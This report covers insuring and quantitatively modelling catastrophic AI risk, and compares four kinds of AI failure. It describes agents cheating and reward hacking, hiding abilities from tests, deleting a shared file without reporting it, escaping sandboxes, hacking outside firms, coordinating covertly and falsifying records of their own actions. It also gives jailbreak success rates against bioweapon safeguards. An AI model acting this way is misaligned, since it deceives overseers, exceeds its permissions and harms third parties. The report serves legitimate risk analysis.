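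Trout nevertheless sees considerable potential in insurance, because developers have many reasons to take too little care. They are racing for market share. A company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its competitors, and a disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all. The founders who most underestimate the danger are also likely to invest the most. Insurance can help by charging developers this year for a disaster that might happen in ten years. Trout expected the main problem to be that developers could not pay the full damages they might owe, but came to think these other pressures matter more. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

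The market won't produce this effect on its own, in Trout's view. The government would have to make insurance compulsory for the few largest developers, and only for the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, would cover them all. It would have no rivals to undercut it and would benefit from any safety research it paid for. Trout would forbid developers from meeting the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that belongs to the company it covers, since it would provide no outside check. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a market for AI insurance, though it did not fund the study.)

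Nuclear power is again the best precedent. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the compulsory liability cover and sends specialised engineers to inspect the plants. The operators also insure their own property through a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island. According to Trout's account, the institute repeatedly warned one company about its plants, then took its warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

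AI developers would find it harder to police one another. American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies when they set up the institute, so they lost little by showing inspectors from other companies how they worked. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an inspector would need to see some of their most valuable secrets. Nuclear inspectors can also tell whether a valve is safe, whereas nobody can yet inspect a model and tell whether it would seize power if it could. An AI mutual could start with things that are easier to check, such as whether a developer protects its models from theft and reports its near misses.

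### When nobody would be left to claim

No payment can compensate for extinction, so a financial scheme can help only by changing what people do beforehand. Private insurance does this badly because premiums depend on expected claims, and nobody would be left to file a claim. Even a well-informed insurer would have no financial reason to charge more for a model that might kill everyone.

An insurer's incentives could even conflict with society's interests. Suppose a safeguard would stop an AI takeover partway, after $20 billion of insured damage, when the takeover would otherwise kill everyone. The safeguard is worth almost any price to society, but with it the insurer would have to pay $20 billion in claims instead of nothing, because no one would be left to file claims after a complete takeover.

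Trout accepts that private insurers can't cover extinction, but argues that reducing smaller catastrophes would also reduce existential risk to the extent that they share causes. This is plausible for weak security, since a thief might use a stolen model to do either limited or enormous damage. It is much less plausible for a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, because such a model would cause no smaller accidents for the insurer to notice.

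A government can charge a fee for the risk of extinction even though it couldn't pay a claim either, as Trout acknowledges. The fee would work as a tax on dangerous training. Unlike an insurer, a government also has reason to value the survival of people who will never file a claim, and it can refuse to permit training when no fee would be high enough.

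## Estimating catastrophic AI risk in numbers

A government that wants to charge for dangerous training runs, or ban some of them, has to estimate the danger first. AI developers mostly measure what their models can do, such as how many hacking exercises a model solves. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that such a score is only an input to a risk estimate. The harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and how the attack unfolds.

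Since 2025, several groups have published methods for estimating harm based on a model's abilities. Most adapt the fault trees and event trees used in nuclear engineering, and one adapts an exercise from terrorism insurance.

### A ransomware gang, step by step

The non-profit SaferAI has developed one of the most detailed methods. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

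1. Choose a set of scenarios that represent the danger.
2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each part for a world without AI, using historical rates where they exist.
4. Choose tests that measure the relevant AI abilities.
5. Ask experts how an AI with a given test result would change each part.
6. Combine the parts into a total.

For deliberate misuse, the expected harm per year is

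$$R = N \times a \times \prod_i p_i \times D$$

where *N* is the number of attackers, *a* the number of attempts each makes in a year, *p*<sub>i</sub> the chance of succeeding at step *i* after succeeding at the steps before it, and *D* the average damage from a successful attack.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs redirecting invoices to states stealing secrets. They published their full working for one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through unpatched software, copies its files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

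They first estimated the number of gangs. They assumed that the main ransomware services have about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out the attacks, and that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of those get in through unpatched software. This leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

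They estimated the number of attempts a year in three rough ways. The gang's working hours would allow about 150, past attacks suggested 350, and a gang that wanted one ransom a month to keep its members motivated would need 400. They settled on 200.

The chances of success at each step came from security reports and the judgement of experts:

| Step | Most likely chance | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
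| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the valuable files | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect the files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control of the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the originals | 80% | 60–90% |
| Get the victim to pay | 30% | 15–50% |

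Multiplying the most likely values gives about a 6% chance that an attack gets as far as encrypting the files. Ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 130 times and collect about 38 ransoms. If each ransom brought in the roughly $100,000 the gangs hope for, the total would be about $4 million a year, not counting what victims spend on recovery. That is a tiny share of global cybercrime losses because the scenario is so narrow. Narrow scenarios are easier to estimate, but covering the whole risk would take a great many of them.

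The ranges matter as much as the best guesses. An attack would have about a 0.11% chance of success if the probability of every step up to encryption were at the bottom of its range, and a 43% chance if every probability were at the top. Neither extreme is likely, so SaferAI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the distribution of the totals.

The team also tested whether its reviewers were paying attention. It gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, after replacing three of them with false figures and explanations. The expert objected to all three. The check is sensible but small, since a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The test also covered estimates for a world without AI, which are the easiest to compare with past attacks.

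### Estimating what AI adds

Murray and colleagues measured hacking ability with two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI that could reliably solve every task up to a certain one but nothing harder. The experts then estimated how many gangs there would be if they all had that AI, and how likely the gangs would be to succeed at each step.

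Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed their answers with the help of superforecasters and estimated again. One scenario had ten parts to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so it required 50 sets of answers from each expert.

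The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because they overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

Because this took so long, the team used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios. For the rest, it asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for anything implausible. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups answered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low,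 the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. The estimates rose much further with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

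The first is the increase in phishing, which consists largely of social engineering, or tricking people into helping an attacker. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the simulated experts had to guess from hacking scores how well an AI would write a convincing email. The guess may well be right, but the benchmarks do little to support it.

The second is that AI appeared to reduce the risk of espionage by elite state hackers and of ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But part of the fall came from the way the method turns ranges into averages. For quantities it uses

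$$\text{mean} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 55, which gives a mean of 16. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference also gives 10 as the most likely value, but with a narrower range of 6 to 14, which lowers the mean to 10. The risk appears to fall by more than a third, even though the best guess is the same.

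The method also handles extreme losses poorly, which matters most for catastrophes. Experts are asked how unsure they are about the average damage, and people find it hard to allow for a rare, enormous loss when they estimate an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately. They also leave any improvement in defences out of their models, and assume that attackers can get round an AI's safeguards.

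There is less to report on biological weapons. SaferAI designed its method to cover them but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Luca Righetti has estimated how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, this doesn't show whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon or another way to use the model. The lack of recent attacks puts only a loose limit on the risk without AI. By the rule of three, twenty years without an attack would give an upper bound of 15% a year.

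### Bands instead of exact figures

SaferAI starts with a few scenarios and studies them closely, so it can miss dangers outside those scenarios. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) present a framework called PRA for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They instead try to cover the whole range of dangers first and accept rougher estimates in return.

An assessor begins with a structured list of the system's "aspects". These include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, its affordances (what its surroundings let it do, such as run code or send messages), and the parts of society it could harm. For each aspect, the assessor asks what could go wrong if the system is good at something or bad at it. For example, a medical model that knows a lot about viruses might help a terrorist, while one that knows too little might give a doctor dangerous advice.

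The assessor then traces paths from the aspects to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. Working backwards can reveal a danger that would be missed by looking at one capability at a time. For example, causing a power cut might require knowledge of control systems, internet access and the ability to work for days without supervision.

Each path gets a band for likelihood and another for severity, typically an order of magnitude wide. The severity scale runs from marginal harm to global catastrophe. One formula that the framework suggests for likelihood is

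$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Wisakanto and colleagues have turned the framework into a workbook, which combines the estimates into a report card and records the assumptions behind them.

Most of this knowledge is too imprecise for a figure such as 3.7% and is better expressed in bands, but multiplying bands quickly increases the uncertainty. Suppose the three probabilities lie between 10% and 100%, between 1% and 10%, and between 1% and 10%. Their product could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 could not tell whether the system met it. Such estimates would still be useful for deciding which of two dangers to work on first, if their bands were far enough apart.

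The formula also fits some dangers better than others. Its middle term needs another meaning when a model escapes human control on its own, because nobody has to misuse the model, as a terrorist would. An assessor also can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way an engineer can divide a power grid into generators and transformers. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

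### Writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues worry most about the dangers that nobody has listed. In their remedy, which they call "dark speculation", one group writes detailed stories of possible disasters, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the two groups repeat the process regularly.

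The model for this is a terrorism exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from the property damage, business interruption and worker injuries that a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta would cause. To do this, insurers must check how many of their policies lie within the affected area. They can't learn this from past claims because no such attack has happened.

An estimate based only on history counts only the kinds of disaster already observed. A new scenario describes a kind that nobody had imagined before, so an underwriter can price it. Suppose the true expected losses are $2 billion a year from observed kinds of disaster, $3 billion from kinds imagined but not yet observed, and $5 billion from kinds nobody has imagined. History alone gives an estimate of $2 billion. Adding the scenarios raises it to $5 billion, which is still only half the true total of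 $10 billion.

The improvement depends on reasonable prices. If the underwriters exaggerated the imagined losses fivefold, the total would be $17 billion, which is $7 billion too high, while the estimate from history alone was $8 billion too low. The best reason to keep the two groups independent is that people who have spent weeks making a disaster vivid are likely to overestimate its probability. The underwriters might also discourage the writers from imagining anything that is hard to price. Carpenter and colleagues expect careful pricing to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since a frightening story may require several unlikely events.

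Carpenter and colleagues want "thick" scenarios, rich in causes and possible countermeasures, because underwriters need that information to estimate the damage. But every added detail makes a scenario less likely. The chance of a bomb on a particular corner in Atlanta is close to zero, so an underwriter has to price a whole class of similar attacks and decide how broad that class is. If two classes overlap, adding their prices counts some disasters twice.

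Drug regulators can usually recognize the harms they are looking for, such as liver damage, and mainly need to find out how often a drug causes them. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms. AI has no comparable vocabulary or reporting systems yet, and writing more scenarios cannot show how many possible disasters no one has imagined.

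### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It compares SaferAI's scenarios with a proposal to use Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. When analysts get new evidence, such as a test result, they can update the probabilities of the connected events. SaferAI's cyber models are Bayesian networks with the benchmark score at the top. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk, and a Bayesian network is one way to do this.

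The tables soon become too large to fill in, because an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities and experts struggle to give even a few good ones. SaferAI keeps its networks small by letting each step depend only on the previous step and the benchmark score. It also leaves out some connections that probably matter. For example, easier attacks should attract more gangs, but SaferAI estimates the number of gangs and their chance of success separately.

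For misuse, at least some of the tables can start from historical data. Criminals attacked companies before they had AI, so analysts can estimate the risk of an attack without AI and ask experts how much AI multiplies that risk. This doesn't work for a model that escapes human control, because without AI that risk is zero, so multiplying it still gives zero. The same problem arises with entirely new kinds of misuse, such as amateur hackers sabotaging a uranium plant. In both cases, analysts have to estimate the risk directly, without a historical rate.

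Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model would try to escape if it had the opportunity, and that an attempt would succeed 1 time in 10. A safety test catches 80% of such models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it would try to escape falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$$

and the risk of a successful escape falls from 1% to about 0.2%. If the company's limit is 0.5%, it can release the model. But if the model can often recognise the test, so that the test catches only 10% of dangerous models, passing it leaves the risk at about 0.9% and the company should not release it.

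The decision depends on how well the test works against a model that is trying to pass, and there is no long record of similar cases to measure that from. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh every other one as models of AI risk grow. If tests understate what an AI can do, whether through lack of effort or because the AI hides its abilities, every estimate based on them will be too low at once, which is a common-cause failure in the risk assessment itself.

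### Checking a model against the world

The main groups of open questions from the workshop included how to validate a model, how to structure it, how much of the danger it should cover, how to collect expert judgements, and who should build and oversee it. Jackson and colleagues aim to separate the questions that need more data from those that reflect disagreement about concepts or a lack of suitable institutions, and to identify which must be settled first, but they don't try to answer them.

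Nuclear engineers could eventually check their calculations against thousands of reactor-years of operation, but a model of AI catastrophe can't be checked that way soon enough to be useful. Suppose one model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year and another gives 1 in 100. Ten years without a disaster would be 99% likely under the first and 90% likely under the second, so that record would barely help us choose between them.

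Researchers can compare methods of estimating risk with one another. SaferAI found that its simulated experts gave similar answers whether it described an AI by its score on one benchmark or another. But as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, two methods that agree can both be wrong.

A better test is to check the smaller predictions inside a model. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions in advance for uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. One of their ransomware models also predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang should carry out many more attacks that combine theft and encryption. The rise should be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. If no rise occurred, that would be strong evidence against the model, but the cause of a rise would be harder to establish because AI, defences and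 criminals' habits all change at the same time.

This works for ransomware because attacks are frequent. For engineered pandemics, researchers can test some early steps, such as whether novices can follow a laboratory protocol, but not whether a terrorist would release the pathogen. For loss of control, they can test whether models cheat or resist being shut down in experiments, but they can't safely test whether that behavior would lead to a successful takeover.

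### The dispute over false precision

Critics say that such models make guesswork look like measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about feelings dressed up as numbers applies to most estimates of what AI adds, since no data connect a benchmark score to the number of gangs. Carpenter and colleagues, who favour careful estimates, make the deeper objection that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes.

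Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a number at least shows where people disagree. Two experts may agree that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime when one expects an increase of 20% and the other 2,000%. A prediction that damage will rise tenfold can also turn out to be wrong, and then the forecasters know they need to revise something.

SaferAI's working supports this reply. Its estimate of 350 attempts a year assumes a gang of ten people, three to four successful attacks per person, and a success rate of about 10%. But three of the four sources for the number of successful attacks count them per affiliate, and SaferAI elsewhere treats an affiliate as a whole gang. If that number applies to gangs, the estimate should be 35 attempts. Readers can find this problem only because SaferAI published its reasoning, and someone with better ransomware data could settle it.

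The reply is weaker for loss of control. The developer in the example assumed a 10% chance that its model would try to escape. Making that assumption visible doesn't help anyone correct it if there is no evidence on whether 1% or 50% would be better. Publishing the number would still show what the decision depends on, and perhaps which experiment to run next, but it wouldn't justify releasing a model just because the total was slightly below a limit.

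Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for the worst events. For example, an engineer might have to show that no single failure can cause a death, however unlikely that failure is. Touzet and colleagues would like the same for AI but acknowledge that developers can't yet give firm guarantees about systems they understand so poorly. They therefore call for research into AI whose safety people can verify.

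### What the EU requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Jackson and colleagues, signatories that develop the most advanced models must both model and estimate systemic risks. These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Measure 3.3 of the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term.

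Researchers don't agree on a definition of "state of the art". Existing standards are little help because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, most predate general-purpose AI. One developer could use a workbook to sort risks into bands, another could build a Bayesian network, and both could call their methods state of the art. A regulator would then struggle to compare their results, or to tell whether either company had chosen its method because it gave a low risk estimate.

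Touzet and colleagues suggest limiting this problem by having developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The auditors would need to see the details, but the public probably couldn't see all of them, since a step-by-step model of a biological attack would also help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour tiered disclosure, in which some people see more than others. They also want permanent institutions to keep the models up to date, since an estimate based on the AI of October 2025 is of little use for judging the AI a company releases a year later.

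## Four kinds of AI failure compared

A developer can count how often its AI agents cheat on coding tasks, but it can only guess at the chance that they will one day take over. Both numbers might appear in the same risk assessment. Five questions help to show which failures actuarial methods can handle:

- Is there a usable base rate?
- Can tests match real use?
- Is the tail bounded, meaning that the largest possible loss has a known limit?
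- Do safeguards and victims fail independently?
- Can society recover and learn?

| | Agents that cheat | Fault in a widely used model | Mass-casualty attack aided by AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Yes, for a given model and type of task | Rough, from other software failures | Weak | None |
| Tests | Mostly | For one company, not for the economy | For some steps | Not for a real chance to seize power |
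| Bounded tail | Yes, if companies limit what agents can do | For insurers, not for society | Roughly for chemicals, hardly for contagious diseases | No |
| Independence | Less in teams than alone | No | For attackers, but not for AI safeguards | No |
| Recovery and learning | Yes | Yes, at a high cost | Usually | Only from attempts that fail |

### Agents that cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores for 20 models, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another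 team was still using and didn't report it.

A company that assigns 10,000 similar tasks a month should expect about 80 cases of cheating with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 6,280 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are good enough for choosing a model and deciding how much checking to pay for.

The average doesn't show how cheating is spread across scenarios, though. A model that scores 4% might cheat in 4% of runs in every scenario, or every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario would see far more cheating than the average suggests. The margins of error are also wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. A low cheating rate also doesn't predict how a model will do on other kinds of failure. When Gray Swan tested whether outsiders could hijack an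 agent with hidden instructions, Google's newest models were among the most resistant.

The rate also doesn't measure how much harm each cheat does. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model rated the harm in 3.4% of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Multiplying 0.8% by 3.4% gives about 1 in 3,700, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra's runs do severe harm. Nobody verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a lost database than about a harmless shortcut. Only 6% of the reports involved cheating to pass a check, which researchers call reward hacking. Far more were about agents that did more than the user had asked.

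Cheating is also difficult to count. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat on hacking tests. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitoring program may miss some cases, and the American standards agency NIST gives a similar warning about its own figures. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, partly solves this by planting shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one, though this doesn't help with shortcuts that nobody planted.

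Agents that work together may cheat much more than agents that work alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If three new agents see each cheat and 44% of them copy it, each cheat leads to about 1.3 more, so one cheat can spread through a company's agents.

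A company can cap its losses by limiting what agents may do. If each of 1,000 agents can spend at most $500, together they can't lose more than $500,000, even if they all cheat on the same day. Developers also seem to be learning, since Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the later Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often. But AISI warns that more capable models could do more damage even if they cheat no more often.

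### A fault in a widely used model

In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but nearly all the machines were working again within about ten days. Insurers can use events like this, along with the 150 or so cyber events that Henderson and colleagues identified, to roughly estimate how often faults might occur in a shared AI model.

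The comparison may understate severity. A computer crash is obvious, but a model that begins approving slightly too many bad loans could do so for months, at hundreds of banks, before anyone connected the cases. The data also go out of date quickly. Insurers usually enter a new market by offering limited cover and expanding it as claims come in. Trout and colleagues expect this to fail for the most advanced AI, because the claims will always come from older systems.

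A bank can find out how it would cope with a failure of its AI model by switching the model off for an hour or deliberately feeding its own systems wrong answers. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask for this kind of test, known as chaos testing, where it applies. But no one can run such a test on the whole economy. If three suppliers had equal shares of the market and one failed, each of the other two would need 50% more computing power to serve the failed supplier's customers. A bank that had planned to switch suppliers might find every other bank trying to do the same.

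Contracts can limit what each insurer pays, but not the failure's harm to society. Leung and colleagues point out that one fault could also cause losses at many insurers at once, which makes those losses harder for reinsurers to spread.

Society would very probably recover, since customers could go back to an older model. Learning from the failure would depend on companies admitting what went wrong. Trout and colleagues want governments to require reports of severe incidents and to set up an anonymous reporting system for the rest, like the one NASA runs for aviation.

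### A mass-casualty attack

Chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been rare, and most have killed few people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and employed trained scientists, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. This record is weak evidence about future attacks because none of the attackers had a capable AI to help them.

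Developers train their models to refuse to help with biological weapons, and Gray Swan measures how often these safeguards fail. A single attempt succeeds 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon.

Gray Swan's public competitions, in which people try to get models to misbehave in many different ways, suggest that attempts are not independent. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, about 1,260 each on average, and 2.8% of those attempts succeeded. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. Yet only 26% of the participants succeeded at all. Many of the others may have given up early, but a minority apparently found methods that worked repeatedly.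 The danger therefore depends less on the average success rate than on whether a would-be terrorist belongs to that minority or can copy its methods.

These figures cover one step of an attack. They don't show how many people would try, or whether the model's answer would be good enough to make a weapon.

How much poison attackers can make and spread limits how many people a chemical attack can kill. The only limit on deaths from a contagious disease is the number of people alive, and the distribution of death tolls from past epidemics already has a very heavy tail.

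Attackers mostly act separately, but one published method of bypassing a safeguard could help all of them. Other defences fail for different reasons, so a DNA supplier that screens its orders or a hospital that spots an outbreak early can still stop an attack after a chatbot has revealed too much. Society would probably recover from most attacks of this kind, though a disease engineered to be far deadlier than Covid-19 might be an exception.

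### Loss of control

No AI has taken over, so there is no base rate for a takeover. But in 2026 developers disclosed several cases in which agents got out of the environments meant to contain them.

The most serious failure happened at OpenAI in July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that the company was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. The models could reach only a service that supplied approved software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, broke into other OpenAI systems and reached the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they guessed that it might hold material about the test.

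METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group.

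In April, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had also gained unauthorised access, which the company realised after the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other firms from supposedly secure environments. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from both companies also attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests.

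Whether these incidents count as near misses depends on the outcome being considered. If the outcome is a cyberattack, the July hack was an accident with limited harm rather than a near miss. It is harder to judge whether the hack was a near miss for a takeover. The agents escaped, worked together for days and found ways to falsify records of their own actions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test's automatic scorer worked. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who says the agent had "not gone rogue" and had simply cheated at its task.

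Woodward is right about the motive, but an agent pursuing a high score has to get through the same sandbox as one pursuing power. The escapes therefore count as near misses for containment. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen after an escape, because an agent pursuing only a score has less reason to resist being shut down.

METR's register *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which predates the July hack, describes a few incidents in which agents did things almost as serious as setting up a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a copy of an AI that runs without permission. The agents appeared far from able to keep such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down. No agent had effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

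That is reassuring only where someone does the monitoring. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company doesn't monitor models under evaluation by default. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards so the test would show what the models could do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the guardrails on its products would have detected the attack. This may be true, but the test setup had weakened several defences at once, which is a common-cause failure. OpenAI concludes that its controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be independent of one another.

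Unlike nuclear engineers, AI developers can't use near misses to estimate the rate of catastrophes, because nobody has the data to tell how likely a near miss is to become one. Suppose AI agents escape ten times a year. If each escape has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the risk is 1% a year. If the chance is 1 in a million, the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year.

Society has a mixed record of learning from these events. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, beginning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. The American nuclear industry missed a similar warning at Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident.

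The law requires AI developers to disclose few incidents. Booth reports that California and New York require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI disclosed the July hack voluntarily. The American nuclear regulator uses a far lower threshold for the near misses it studies.

Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes Senator Josh Hawley on liability: "if you break it, you pay for it." Under that rule, the payment for the July hack might be small, since the damage was limited. Weil proposes punitive damages to increase liability in such cases.

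### Plans for the severe cases

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. It also reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. That November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported in *Sock puppets* (2026).

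The former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects the danger to grow once AI systems do most AI research. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he guesses that companies have about a 50% chance of automating that research by the end of 2028. They would then run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the group that attacked Hugging Face.

Spread over ten years, Hubinger's 10% is about 1% a year, roughly 100 times HSE's limit for a member of the public. Both Hubinger's 10% and Christiano's three years rest on judgement rather than past cases. Christiano does propose a mechanism, in which models learn to game the grading because training rewards them for high scores rather than for actually helping people. If this is right, the cheating that Gray Swan measures is an early form of the behaviour that could lead to a takeover. Faisal mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned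 to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. That supports the mechanism but doesn't show how soon a takeover might come.

**Resilience.** Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of AI existential risk as a basis for policy, and want governments to make society better at withstanding and repairing harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, partly because organisations won't trust it with important work until it has proved reliable at less important work. They therefore think society can learn from small failures even as AI becomes very capable. They also worry that rules that leave AI in the hands of a few companies create single points of failure. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives limits on releasing open models as an example of a burdensome restriction, which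 would fall hardest on the people who benefit from those models.

Better cybersecurity and defences against epidemics would help with shared faults and terrorist attacks, however likely a takeover is. But the July hack counts against the claim that caution among customers will keep people safe, because most of the hacking was done by an internal research model that no customer had trusted with anything. Resilience did work as intended when Hugging Face noticed the attack and reported it to the police before knowing its source.

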